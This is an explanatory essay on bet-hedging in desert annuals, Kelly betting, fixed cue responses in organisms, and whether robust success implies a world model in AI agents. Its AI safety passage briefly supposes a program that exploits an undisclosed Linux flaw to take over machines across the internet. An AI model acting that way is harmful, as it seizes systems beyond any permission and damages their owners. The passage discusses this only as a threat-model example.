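# Bet-hedging, open-loop strategies and the inference from robust success to world models

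## The inference from success to an internal model

Some organisms and machines do well across widely varying conditions without predicting them. Some spread their risk through what biologists call bet-hedging, a strategy that lowers average success but also reduces its variation across generations. Others follow a course of action fixed in advance, or give a fixed response to each signal. These strategies matter to the theory of agents because several theorems, most of them from artificial intelligence research, state that a system that succeeds across enough situations contains a model of its world.

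The winter annuals of the Sonoran Desert are a well-studied case of hedging. Near Tucson, Arizona, they germinate after rain between October and January, flower in early spring and die before the heat and drought of May. A plant whose offspring all germinated at once could lose its whole line in one bad season. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, used field records for twelve species. In an average year, 69 percent of seeds germinated in the species with the highest rate and 9 percent in the species with the lowest. The rest stay in the soil. *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, from the University of Arizona's Desert Laboratory, explains that some do so even when conditions are favorable. No special signal seems to make all the seeds germinate. Adondakis and Venable (2004), in *Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran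 Desert Annuals*, exposed seeds of eight species to combinations of summer heat and moisture, germination temperature, day length and starting date, and many viable seeds germinated under none of them.

Gremer and colleagues found that in all twelve species, more seeds tended to germinate in years when the plants went on to yield more, so the conditions that trigger germination carry some information about the season ahead. But they predict it poorly. In simulations, a plant that germinated fully in good years and not at all in bad ones outcompeted the real strategy in every species. Seeds germinate without reliable information about whether the rain will last, yet the lineage survives both wet and dry years, which raises the question of what its success shows about the inside of a seed.

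### The argument and its weak points

Call a world model any information in a system from which one could predict, at least approximately, the consequences of actions in its environment. The inference then goes like this:

1. The system succeeds in many different environments.
2. Success in many different environments requires knowledge of how they work.
3. So the system contains a model of them.

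In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that Conant and Ashby's paper does not quite prove this claim, and that the field of Artificial Life has since produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

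There is nonetheless a serious case for the claim about knowledge. Thane Ruthenis sketched it in a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. To control some distant part of the world, a system has to cancel out everything else that acts on that part, and it has to predict those influences to cancel them in time. Ruthenis also recognized that simple rules are enough when little disturbs the target. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without predicting anything, and the argument applies only when something like a hostile civilization is trying to cool the room down. The inference therefore depends a good deal on what disturbances the environments contain, and the number of environments alone can't establish it.

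The argument can also fail at its last step. Even if somebody or something needed knowledge for the system to succeed, that knowledge may not be in the system now. For example, an engineer can use knowledge of the local climate to set a timer, then leave it to run on its own.

### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant, who works in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), asked in 2019 whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, a research group in the same field, calls the claim that it does a "pre-formal conjecture", since nobody has yet settled what its terms mean.

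Wentworth built a research program around results of this kind. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as one that describes what internal organization a selection process will favor in some broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning model or competition for profit. One suggested starting point comes from biology: organisms that stay in one place do not usually evolve brains, and a general theorem about agents might explain why. In the 2022 essay, Wentworth asks for a theorem showing that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process as working parts, each joined to the rest through a narrow interface. The model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Wentworth does not count a proof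 that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts.

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) is the most explicit attempt to say what the theorem would look like. Altair calls a system an "agent" only if it has a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose among those outcomes. A policy, which may or may not have this structure, is a rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed and its goal, if it was given one.

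The construction starts from a class of environments and a class of policies. Run every policy in every environment for *T* time steps and score how well it does overall. Throw out each policy that falls more than some margin short of the ideal score. What remains will still include lookup tables, which list an action for every possible sequence of observations and have no internal structure worth the name. Altair removes them by capping the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence it might meet, so it grows exponentially with time: with only two possible observations per step, the thirtieth step alone calls for more than a billion rows. A policy that compresses the same behavior into fewer symbols can pass under the cap, and Altair's hope is that the structure of the compression turns out to be agent structure. (The cap cannot fall below the length of an actual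 agent, or nothing competent would survive it.)

The hoped-for theorem would give a minimum amount of agent structure that a trained system must have, based on its size, how long it ran and how well it performed. As runs lengthen and the permitted shortfall in performance shrinks, that minimum should rise toward the full amount. Altair acknowledges that this is not yet even a conjecture, because "amount of agent structure" has no definition. He also acknowledges that it may be false, because there could be policies that perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure.

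Altair's own example shows how easily that can happen. Suppose the environments are mazes without loops, and success means eventually reaching the exit. Then the rule "stay against the left wall" always succeeds. Every wrong turn leads only to dead ends, and a walker who follows the wall goes down one side of a dead end and back along the other. The walker therefore passes through each corridor at most twice, once in each direction, and must eventually reach the exit. The walker never needs to know where the exit is, where they are, or which corridors they have already walked.

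Keeping one hand on the wall solves every maze without loops, and there are infinitely many of them. This rule is also far shorter than any planner, so a cap on description length can't exclude it; only a change in the task can. If the maze has loops, a walker whose hand rests on a detached block of wall will circle the block forever. If walkers are scored on speed, one with a map beats one who explores every dead end on the way. Altair accordingly asks for a diverse class of environments, where "diverse" has to mean that no single trick covers the class.

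### Four ways to water a garden

Wall-following is one way of doing without a model, and there are others. Suppose the job is to keep a garden bed moist.

A garden timer that opens a water valve for ten minutes at six every morning follows an open-loop strategy, a course of action fixed in advance and carried out without sensing anything along the way. It therefore waters the garden even during a thunderstorm. A switch that opens the valve for ten minutes whenever the air passes 30 degrees produces a cue-triggered response, which means it follows a fixed rule that maps a sensed cue to a response and does not correct itself based on the outcome. If the hose has split and the water is running into the street, the switch will still open the valve for ten minutes on the next hot day.

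With a probe in the soil, the valve can open when the bed is drier than a set level and close when it reaches that level. This is feedback control, or acting repeatedly on the sensed difference between the present state and a wanted one. It copes with a leaky hose, a heat wave or a neighbor's sprinkler without any information about them. Model-based control chooses actions by predicting their consequences with an internal model. Such a controller uses the forecast and the way the soil drains to predict tomorrow's soil moisture under several watering schedules, then picks the schedule with the best predicted result. It can leave the valve shut over dry soil because rain is due at midnight, whereas control based on the probe alone would open it. A controller can also combine the two methods by using the probe's readings to correct its predictions.

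The wall-follower belongs with the soil probe because it keeps sensing its contact with the wall and restoring it. The desert annuals combine a cue with a hedge, since rain triggers only some of the seeds. A lineage hedges by spreading its members over possible outcomes, and it can do this alongside any of the four strategies. For example, a gardener with a timer hedges by planting half the bed with cacti and half with lettuce.

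### What "has a world model" can mean

In a suitable climate, all four devices keep the garden alive. One could also say that each "has a model" of the garden, because people use that phrase for claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that an observer can infer information about the world from the policy. A visitor who sees a timer set to water for ten minutes a day in July and not at all in January can infer that the summers are dry. Germination fractions are informative in the same way. Gremer and colleagues calculated the best fraction for each species from its record of good and bad years, and the calculated values correlated with those in the field at about 0.65. Someone who knew only the fractions could make a fair guess at which species fare most erratically in the desert. The claim can be true even if nothing in the seed accesses this information.

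A further claim is that some part of the system represents the world, so that its states stand in for states of something outside. The soil probe's reading does this for moisture, and a stored map would do it for a maze. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines a world model at about this level. Its definition concerns a network's internals. Even perfect accuracy isn't enough to infer a model, since a programmer could write a table that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe, and it seems unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game.

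Virgo and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them based on what it senses. The model is then part of the observer's stance toward the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real features of the system's dynamics. They account for the agents that seem to have no model by allowing the model to be trivial. The drawback is that having a model, in their sense, no longer distinguishes a planner from a thermostat.

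The strongest claim is that the system uses its representation to make predictions and chooses what to do based on them. This is usually what AI researchers mean by a world model. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes a representation inside an AI system that the system uses to evaluate decisions before acting on them. *World model*, a companion page to Dovetail's, describes the model's purpose as predicting the outcomes of candidate actions. The forecasting controller is the only garden device that does this.

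However, a system can predict in order to choose without having a separate part that does the predicting. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the parts of the brain that predict are not functionally separate from those that control muscles and store memories. Alex Flint, in another comment on Wentworth's essay, described an algorithm that starts with some plan, samples a batch of possible world models, scores each by how well it meets the modeling objective, nudges the plan in the direction the better-scoring models favor, and then samples again. The algorithm plans by prediction, but its memory never holds the system's overall picture of the world, so a search for a separate model module would miss it. Wentworth's demand for separate parts with narrow interfaces is thus stricter than the claim that a system plans by prediction.

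### Why the difference matters for AI

Developers judge AI systems largely by how they behave on a sample of inputs, but many different mechanisms could produce the same behavior on that sample. The companion page *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different methods. It argues that agent-like behavior on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure implies that it will. For example, if the garden devices were moved to another climate, the timer would still deliver its ten minutes, while the forecasting controller would work out a new schedule for the new weather and soil.

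That is too strong as a general rule. A planner with a wrong model can fail badly in new surroundings, while the soil probe works well in them without any planner. A fixed strategy also doesn't always lose much by being fixed. Ortiz-Ross (2025), in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments*, reports on models that Cuello and colleagues built from thirty years of data on ten Sonoran annuals. In the models, every species became scarcer under the rainfall predicted for the future, but letting the plants switch immediately to the ideal germination strategy helped only some species, and only a little. The advantage of a planner is that it may work out a response that neither its designer nor its history supplied.

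The possibility that a system could succeed without an internal model is a concern for AI safety. Dovetail argues that if the agent structure conjecture is mostly true, performance alone puts a bound on how much of an agent a system is. If it is false, systems can perform reliably across a wide range of environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects those to be less dangerous. Even so, a system with no world model or planner could do real damage. Flint imagined a computer programmed to wait 24 hours and then use an undisclosed flaw in Linux to take over machines across the internet. Adam Jermyn replied that it would succeed only until someone patched the flaw, while a system that could model and plan would look for another.

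## How spreading risk works without information

A desert annual that leaves viable seeds in the ground during a good year gives up offspring it could have had. It can still have more descendants in the long run, because lineages grow by multiplication. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (Frank, 2011) gives a simple example. One individual has two offspring, each of which has two, making four grandchildren. Another has three offspring, each of which has one, making three grandchildren. Both lines average two offspring per generation, but the steadier one ends up larger.

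If a lineage starts with N₀ members and multiplies by R₁ in the first generation, R₂ in the second and so on, it has N₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × R_T members after T generations. Taking logarithms turns the product of the factors into a sum, and dividing that sum by T gives their average logarithm, which is the long-term growth rate. Its exponential is the geometric mean fitness, the constant factor that would have produced the same final size. In Frank's example, the geometric mean of 3 and 1 is √3, or about 1.73, while their arithmetic mean is 2. For a given arithmetic mean, variation always lowers the geometric mean, which is roughly μ − σ²/2μ for factors with mean μ and small variance σ².

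A single zero makes the whole product zero, however good the other years were, but the arithmetic mean can still be high. *On population growth in a randomly varying environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) showed that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. This is possible because a few extremely lucky histories account for the expected size.

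### Cohen's seeds

Dan Cohen applied this reasoning to annual plants in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). Cohen's model allows any distribution of yields, but Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, set out a simple version with only two kinds of year. Good years come with probability *p*, and the seeds receive no cue about which kind is coming. Each year a fraction *g* of the seeds germinates. A seed that germinates leaves *Y* new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and the plant dies either way. A dormant seed is still viable the next year with probability *s*.

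In a good year the lineage therefore multiplies by gY + (1 − g)s, and in a bad year only the dormant seeds count, so it multiplies by (1 − g)s. Over a long run, a share *p* of the years is good, which gives the long-term growth rate:

p log(gY + (1 − g)s) + (1 − p) log((1 − g)s)

The order of the years makes no difference. A higher *g* raises the first term and lowers the second, and the best fraction is the one at which a small change in *g* raises one term exactly as much as it lowers the other:

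p(Y − s) / (gY + (1 − g)s) = (1 − p) / (1 − g)

Solving for *g* gives the best fraction, usually written g∗:

g∗ = (pY − s) / (Y − s)

This holds when pY is greater than *s*, meaning that a germinating seed leaves more seeds on average than a dormant one. Otherwise the best fraction is zero, and dormancy only slows the lineage's decline toward extinction.

Suppose that six years in ten are good, a germinated seed yields ten seeds in a good year, and a dormant seed has an 80 percent chance of lasting the year. Then g∗ is (6 − 0.8)/(10 − 0.8), or about 0.565. The lineage multiplies by 6 in good years and shrinks to about 0.35 of its size in bad ones. Its growth rate is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.348, or about 0.653 nats, which amounts to a factor of 1.92 a year. Other fractions compare as follows:

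| Fraction germinating | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Long-term factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 3.56 | 0.56 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| 0.565 | 6.00 | 0.35 | 3.74 | 1.92 |
| 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.16 | 4.96 | 1.69 |
| 0.95 | 9.54 | 0.04 | 5.74 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 6.00 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean rises with the fraction of seeds that germinate and is highest at full germination, even though a fully germinating lineage dies out in the first bad year. Over ten years, a seed from that lineage has about 60 million expected descendants. That number comes entirely from a 0.6 percent chance of ten good years in a row, which would produce ten billion descendants. In a decade with six good years and four bad ones, a seed from the lineage with the best fraction has about 680 descendants, while one from the fully germinating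 lineage has none.

The seeds in this model have no information about the coming year, and every year many of them do the wrong thing. In a good year 43 percent of the seeds stay in the ground, and in a bad year 57 percent germinate and die without offspring. The lineage still succeeds, and its whole policy is a single number, the fraction of seeds that germinate.

Nor does that number have to be very accurate. With these values, the lineage grows at any fixed fraction between about 5 and 95 percent, so mere persistence requires hardly any fit between the plant and its desert. Competition requires more. A lineage that germinates at 30 percent grows by 70 percent a year, which sounds healthy, but after fifty typical years it would be less than a four-hundredth the size of a lineage at the best fraction that started level with it. (A plant with a cue about the coming year could do better still,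 as a later section explains.)

### The gambler's case

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, had already worked out the same mathematics for a gambler who reinvests all winnings. Suppose the gambler wins each even-money bet with probability 0.6. Staking everything each time maximizes expected wealth but leads to certain ruin if the betting goes on indefinitely. The gambler's fortune grows fastest, by about 2 percent per bet, when the stake is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20 percent, of the current fortune. Staking 40 percent slowly loses money, even though each bet is favorable.

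Cohen's formula gives the same answer for *Y* = 2 and *s* = 1. Dormant seeds correspond to the money the gambler holds back, and germinating seeds correspond to the money bet at odds of *Y*/*s*.

Kelly's justification for maximizing the average logarithm doesn't depend on how cautious the gambler is or how they value money. With probability one, a gambler who stakes the growth-maximizing fraction eventually gets ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stays ahead. The same is true of a plant lineage that germinates the growth-maximizing fraction of its seeds each year, compared with a lineage that germinates any other fixed fraction.

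Kelly also considered a gambler who spreads the whole fortune over several outcomes, only one of which pays. The biological counterpart is a lineage with several types of members, each able to survive in only one environment. Let pᵢ be the probability of environment *i*, xᵢ the share of offspring of the type that survives there, and mᵢ the factor by which that type multiplies. When environment *i* occurs, the whole lineage multiplies by xᵢmᵢ. The growth rate is therefore the sum of pᵢ log xᵢ over all environments, plus the sum of pᵢ log mᵢ. The second sum doesn't depend on the shares. With two environments, the first sum is p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x), which is highest when *x* = *p*.

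The best proportions thus equal the probabilities of the environments, whatever the yields. Suppose that wet years come 60 percent of the time, that the wet-year type leaves a hundred offspring in them, and that the dry-year type leaves only two in dry years. The best mixture is still 60 to 40. Raising the wet-year type's yield from ten to a hundred multiplies the lineage's size in wet years by ten for every possible mixture, so it doesn't change which mixture is best. Kelly noted with some surprise that, in the equivalent result for betting, the gambler ignores the posted odds.

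The result depends on the assumption that the wrong type contributes nothing to the next generation. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, list this as a separate assumption of their model, and the yields matter when it fails. Cohen's dormant seeds also survive good years, so the best germination fraction is 0.565 rather than 0.6. As *Y* grows, these surviving seeds matter less in good years and the best fraction approaches *p*, reaching 0.597 at a yield of 100.

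*Phenotypic diversity and population growth in fluctuating environment* (Dombry, Mazza and Bansaye, 2009) covers the general case in which types still leave some offspring outside their own environment. In its numerical example, two environments are equally common, and each of two types leaves 1.5 offspring on average in its own environment and 0.6 in the other. Either type alone has a geometric mean growth factor of about 0.95 per generation and dies out. But if every parent produces the two types in equal shares, the lineage grows by 5% every generation.

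Strictly speaking, this isn't bet-hedging, because bet-hedging lowers the arithmetic mean and this mixture has the same arithmetic mean as either type alone. It becomes bet-hedging if the first environment occurs 60 percent of the time. The best mixture is then about 73 percent of the first type. Compared with producing only that type, it lowers the arithmetic mean from 1.14 to 1.09 and raises the geometric mean from 1.04 to 1.07. Once the first environment occurs more than about 71 percent of the time, the lineage does best by producing only the first type.

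Rivoire and Leibler describe the lineage as a portfolio, with types in place of assets and offspring in place of returns. They also point out that a population, unlike a portfolio, has no investor who gathers information in one place, has a goal and decides on the proportions. Those proportions come from what happens separately in each organism.

### Several types or one safe type

A mixture that lowers the arithmetic mean and raises the geometric mean is a case of diversified bet-hedging, in which a genotype produces several types of offspring. In conservative bet-hedging, the genotype produces a single safe type that does tolerably in all conditions. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) describes both as ways of being a generalist, either through individuals that can each cope with everything or through a family that contains a specialist for each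 situation.

Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated conservative bet-hedging as a choice between a safe option that always yields 1.8 and a risky option that yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability. The risky option has the higher arithmetic mean, 2 against 1.8. But if everyone who chooses it in a given generation gets the same result, its geometric mean across generations is √(0.2 × 3.8), or about 0.87, so a lineage that always takes the risk shrinks toward extinction.

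Breeding dates in birds are a possible natural example. Chicks that hatch somewhat late may compete less well, but a brood that hatches too early can miss the peak in food and fail completely, so it is safer to aim a little late. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) warn in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* that some of this delay is insurance. If birds can't hit the ideal date exactly, aiming late raises even their arithmetic mean success, because fewer broods hatch disastrously early. Only a further delay, one that lowers the arithmetic mean and raises the geometric mean, counts as bet-hedging. The amount of conservative hedging is the difference between the date that maximizes the geometric mean and the date that maximizes the arithmetic mean.

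A formula of Frank's shows how the two kinds of hedging are related. When average success is near one and fluctuations are small, the long-term success of a genotype is about

μ − ρσ²/2

where μ is the mean success of its members, σ² is the variance of an individual's success, and ρ is the correlation between the successes of two members. A conservative hedge lowers σ² by making each individual's life less of a gamble. A diversified hedge lowers ρ, since offspring of different types don't all fail together. Each may cost something in μ. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, accordingly describe a three-way trade-off between means, variances and correlations.

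Whether a mixture or a single safe type does better depends on how good the safe type is. Dombry and colleagues' half-and-half mixture multiplies by 1.05 in every generation, so a safe type that left 1.1 offspring in both environments would outgrow it, while one that left 1.0 would not. A lineage can also combine the two strategies. In the 2018 model, the best conservative shift became smaller as the offspring became more diverse.

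### Shared and independent risk

Hedging helps when bad luck hits a whole generation at once. Suppose instead that each individual that gambles on 0.2 or 3.8, rather than taking the safe 1.8, gets its own coin toss. Among a thousand risk-takers, about half win and half lose in every generation, and their average payoff rarely strays more than about 0.1 from 2. The risky lineage therefore roughly doubles each generation and outgrows the safe one. Each gamble is as risky as before, but the results are averaged within each generation before growth compounds across generations.

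Kelly described a gambler in a similar position, whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Because his results add up rather than compound, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

In Frank's formula, ρ is very small when individuals face independent risks. Two randomly chosen copies of a gene are then correlated only because the same individual might be picked twice, so in a large population ρσ²/2 is almost zero and success depends almost entirely on the arithmetic mean. For a desert annual, drought is mostly a shared risk, while the risk of a mouse eating a particular seed is closer to independent. A seed bank is worth the reduction in average yield because it protects against drought, but if mice were the only danger, a large population would do better by maximizing its average yield.

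Real risks often lie in between. In their 2019 simulations, Haaland and colleagues varied how much individuals shared the same conditions and how many separate gambles each took before reproducing. Risk-taking evolved when payoffs were less correlated between individuals and when each lifetime contained more gambles. Repetition within a lifetime averages out luck much as a large population does. With the payoffs above, five gambles per lifetime make the two options roughly equal, even if every individual shares the result of each gamble. Repetition therefore favors risk-taking more in foraging, which an animal does many times, than in the timing of its only brood.

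Biologists have nevertheless proposed hedges against independent risks. Female sierra dome spiders mate first with the winner of a fight between males and then with other males chosen at random, which may protect them if all the fighters were weak. According to models of large, well-mixed populations, selection should hardly favor such behavior. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, found an exception. In their model, when an individual dies, its neighbors compete to fill the vacant place with their offspring. If there are only a few neighbors, their individual luck doesn't average out, and hedging against independent risk can evolve however large the whole population is.

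### What the geometric mean leaves out

Under the growth formula, a lineage can shrink to any fraction of its size and still recover. Real lineages consist of whole individuals, so a small lineage can die out in a bad period that a large one would survive. In *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026) simulated a population capped at 100 individuals in an environment that switched at random between favorable and harsh. One type grew fast in favorable periods and died fast in harsh ones, while the other did both slowly. Average growth was highest when about 80 percent of newborns were of the fast type, but extinction was rarest when almost none were. When strategies could mutate, populations evolved a mixture between these two values. With higher caps, the evolved mixture was closer to the one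 that maximizes growth.

The best way to spread risk also depends on the time horizon. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations with the same geometric mean, 0.95, but different amounts of variation. All would eventually die out, but the more variable ones were more likely to survive for a hundred generations. In another example, parents divided their offspring between a rich habitat with occasional catastrophes and a poorer, steady one. Populations that used both habitats survived better than those that used only one, but the best division depended on how many generations the simulation ran.

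Frank adds that lineages compete for limited resources, so the growth of one depends on how common its rivals are. When lineages compete separately in many local patches, two types can coexist indefinitely even if one has a higher geometric mean. The best germination fraction in Cohen's model is therefore the right target for a large lineage over a long time, but a less reliable guide to what a small or crowded population will evolve.

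### How one genotype produces several types

The mixture has to come from a single genotype. If some plants carried a gene for germinating at once and others a gene for never germinating, the first bad year would kill all the plants of the first type, and seeds of the second type would decay in the soil without reproducing. A lasting seed bank requires plants that each produce some seeds that germinate at once and some that stay dormant. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* defines biological bet-hedging as variable expression of one genotype, but notes that this is hard in practice to distinguish from a genetically mixed population.

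In microbes, much of the variation comes from chance events in gene expression, the process by which a cell makes proteins from its genes. Levien, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Non-genetic variability*, explain that a cell may contain only a few copies of a given protein or of the RNA that encodes it, so the numbers vary considerably between genetically identical cells. Some gene circuits, such as the lactose uptake system of the bacterium *E. coli*, have two stable states, and a chance fluctuation can put sister cells in different states. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* generates variation another way, by dividing unequally into daughter cells that differ in size and growth rate.

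Persister cells are a well-known result of such variation. They grow slowly or not at all and survive antibiotics that kill their genetically identical relatives. Levien and colleagues describe an experiment in which Balaban and colleagues grew *E. coli* in tiny channels where they could follow each line of cells, then added the antibiotic ampicillin. They traced the survivors back and found that these cells had become persisters at random before the drug arrived, so the drug can't have triggered the change.

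In plants and animals, chance during development can have a similar effect, and the amount of variation it produces is partly heritable. *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* (Scheiner, 2014) simulated organisms with five genes that set the average value of a trait and five that set how far individuals deviate from it at random. When conditions varied only over time, selection hardly increased this randomness until fluctuations exceeded the range of conditions a fixed trait value could tolerate. Beyond that, it rose substantially and average fitness fell.

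Random variation on its own is therefore weak evidence of hedging. Growth rates in a laboratory colony of *E. coli* typically vary by 6 to 18 percent around their mean, which Levien and colleagues suggest may be an unavoidable byproduct of cell chemistry. *Adaptive noise* sets a stricter test, under which variation counts as hedging only if it lowers arithmetic mean fitness and raises geometric mean fitness. Haaland and colleagues (2019) complain that biologists often call variation a diversified hedge without checking for this trade-off.

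Microbes can also change type during their lives, which matters when each environment lasts for many generations. A population that has spent a long time in good conditions consists almost entirely of the type that grows fastest there, so some cells need to keep switching to the other type. If cells switch too often, many of them are always the wrong type, but if they switch too rarely, few survive when conditions change. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments* (2025) describes Kussell and Leibler's result that the best switching rates equal those of the environment when populations grow fast compared with the rate of change. If good conditions turn bad about once in a hundred hours, each cell suited to good conditions should switch at random about once in a hundred hours, without sensing anything.

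## Fixed programs and fixed responses to cues, in organisms and machines

A microbe that switches type at random needs no information about its surroundings, but many other organisms use such information to develop differently in different conditions, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. The reaction norm is the inherited rule that determines which form develops in which condition. It can be gradual, as when a plant's stem grows longer in deeper shade, or a developmental switch, which produces one form below a threshold and another above it. In both cases the response depends on a cue the organism senses, but the rule linking cue to response is fixed, and a bad outcome doesn't change it.

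*Life in fluctuating environments* (Bernhardt, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) uses copepods to show how such responses differ from feedback. These tiny crustaceans feed on algae near the surface of the sea, where predators hunt by sight during the day. When the light changes at sunrise, they swim down before the surface is bright, whether or not a predator is near. They also have sensitive hairs that bend when a predator approaches, and they swim away until they no longer detect it. This second response is feedback, so it can't begin until the danger has arrived. The response to light starts before the danger arrives, but it works only as long as sunrise continues to precede danger.

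Bernhardt and colleagues use the term "internal model" broadly, attributing one to any organism that responds to cues in this way and saying that a network of genes can encode one. An observer could infer from the copepod's behavior that daylight is dangerous, but the animal can follow the rule without predicting what would happen if it stayed at the surface.

### When an organism commits

Phantom midge larvae eat the young of the water flea *Daphnia pulex* and release chemicals as they feed. *Daphnia* embryos exposed to these chemicals grow into juveniles with small spikes on the back of the neck, which make them harder for the larvae to catch and swallow. In the laboratory, water that has held midge larvae brings out the spikes even with no predator in the dish.

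A water flea can change the shape of its shell only when it molts. A juvenile without spikes therefore stays that way until its next molt, however many midge larvae appear. One that has grown spikes still bears the disadvantages, often including later maturity, even if the larvae have gone. The rule for growing spikes also doesn't depend on whether they are working.

Some insects commit much further ahead. The flesh fly *Sarcophaga crassipalpis* survives winter as a dormant pupa, a state called diapause. Whether it enters diapause depends largely on day length during the last days before birth, while the embryo is still inside its mother, and the first days of larval life. Short days then usually lead to a dormant pupa, and long days to one that develops straight into an adult. Day length is a good cue because it depends only on latitude and date, whereas a cold week in September may precede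 a warm month. But the insect senses it well before dormancy begins. A pupa in diapause stays dormant through a mild autumn in which another generation might have succeeded, and a fly that has already emerged can't become a pupa again when frost comes early.

Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, argue that selection favors plasticity when conditions are uncertain and the available cues reduce that uncertainty. They cite Carroll and Corneli's study of soapberry bugs. In Oklahoma, where the ratio of males to females varies unpredictably between generations, males adjust how much they guard their mates to the ratio they have experienced. In Florida, where the ratio is steadier, males have a flat reaction norm, meaning that they guard by a fixed amount even when experimenters vary the ratio in the laboratory.

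When conditions change gradually, a late cue usually predicts adult life better than an early one, so committing early risks a poor match to adult conditions. But sometimes an old cue is the best predictor. In the cichlid fish *Simochromis pleurospilus*, juveniles and adults live in different habitats. Mothers adjust their investment in eggs to the food they found when they were young, because their present surroundings are a poor guide to what their offspring will meet.

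### When the cue stops predicting

Snowshoe hares turn white for the winter at a time set by day length, which worked well as long as snow arrived at about the same time each year. *Camouflage mismatch in seasonal coat color due to decreased snow duration* (Mills et al., 2013) reports on wild hares tracked through three years with very different amounts of snow. The hares began to change color on about the same dates each year. They could somewhat adjust the speed of the spring molt, but not the autumn molt. Mills and colleagues expect that, unless the timing evolves, white hares will spend four to eight times as many days on bare ground by the end of the century.

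Mayflies find water by flying toward the horizontally polarized light it reflects. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) reports that dry asphalt, a newer surface, reflects such light too. Mayflies swarm and mate above roads and lay their eggs on them, and the eggs die. A dark, smooth road can be more attractive to them than the stream beside it. Testing for wetness before laying would prevent the mistake, but the mayflies' rule doesn't include that step.

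Acting on a cue helps an organism avoid responding too late, but it risks responding unnecessarily. In an example from Bernhardt and colleagues, a rise in water temperature usually comes shortly before a fall in oxygen, so an organism can switch to a metabolism that needs no oxygen as soon as the water warms. One that waited for the oxygen to fall would always switch late. But if the water warms without losing oxygen, the organism that follows temperature will switch unnecessarily, while one that responds to oxygen itself will correctly stay as it is. A long record of success with a cue is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once the cue no longer predicts its usual consequence. Bernhardt and colleagues expect more such failures as people change the climate and the sensory surroundings of other species.

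### Sensing as a gamble

A cue can also be noisy from the start, like the rain that triggers germination in the desert annuals. An organism that responds to a noisy cue is in effect gambling, although biologists often treat sensing and bet-hedging as alternatives.

In *When sensing is gambling*, Maxwell and Magwene (2017) engineered yeast cells whose response to a cue in their surroundings made them do better in some conditions and worse in others. Sensing alone produced a diversified hedge, so the cells needed no separate internal source of randomness. Mutations that changed the reaction norm also changed the mixture of types, so natural selection could tune such a hedge.

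Xue, Sartori and Leibler (2019), in *Geometry of Environment-to-Phenotype Mapping*, worked out when such a gamble is worthwhile. In their model, each individual receives its own noisy cue about the environment, and a fixed rule determines its form from that cue. They searched for the rule with the highest long-term growth rate. When cues were accurate, the best rule matched form to environment. When cues were very noisy and a moderate mismatch did little harm, the best rule ignored them and always produced the same intermediate form.

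When cues were noisy and selection was strong, the intermediate form did badly everywhere. The best rule therefore used the cue again, which was surprising because the cue carried almost no information. Each individual developed into one of the specialized forms according to the cue it received. The rule was deterministic, but randomness in the cues spread the lineage over several forms.

Errors in responding to cues act as a hedge only if individuals make them separately. Suppose an organism leaves 2 offspring if its form matches the environment and 0.1 if it doesn't, and that cues are right 80 percent of the time. If each individual receives its own cue, 80 percent of the lineage matches in every generation, and the lineage multiplies by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.62. If all individuals share one cue, the whole lineage matches in only four generations out of five, and over the long term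 it multiplies by 2^0.8 × 0.1^0.2, or about 1.10, per generation. Day length is the same for every hare on a hillside, so relying on it offers little protection of this kind.

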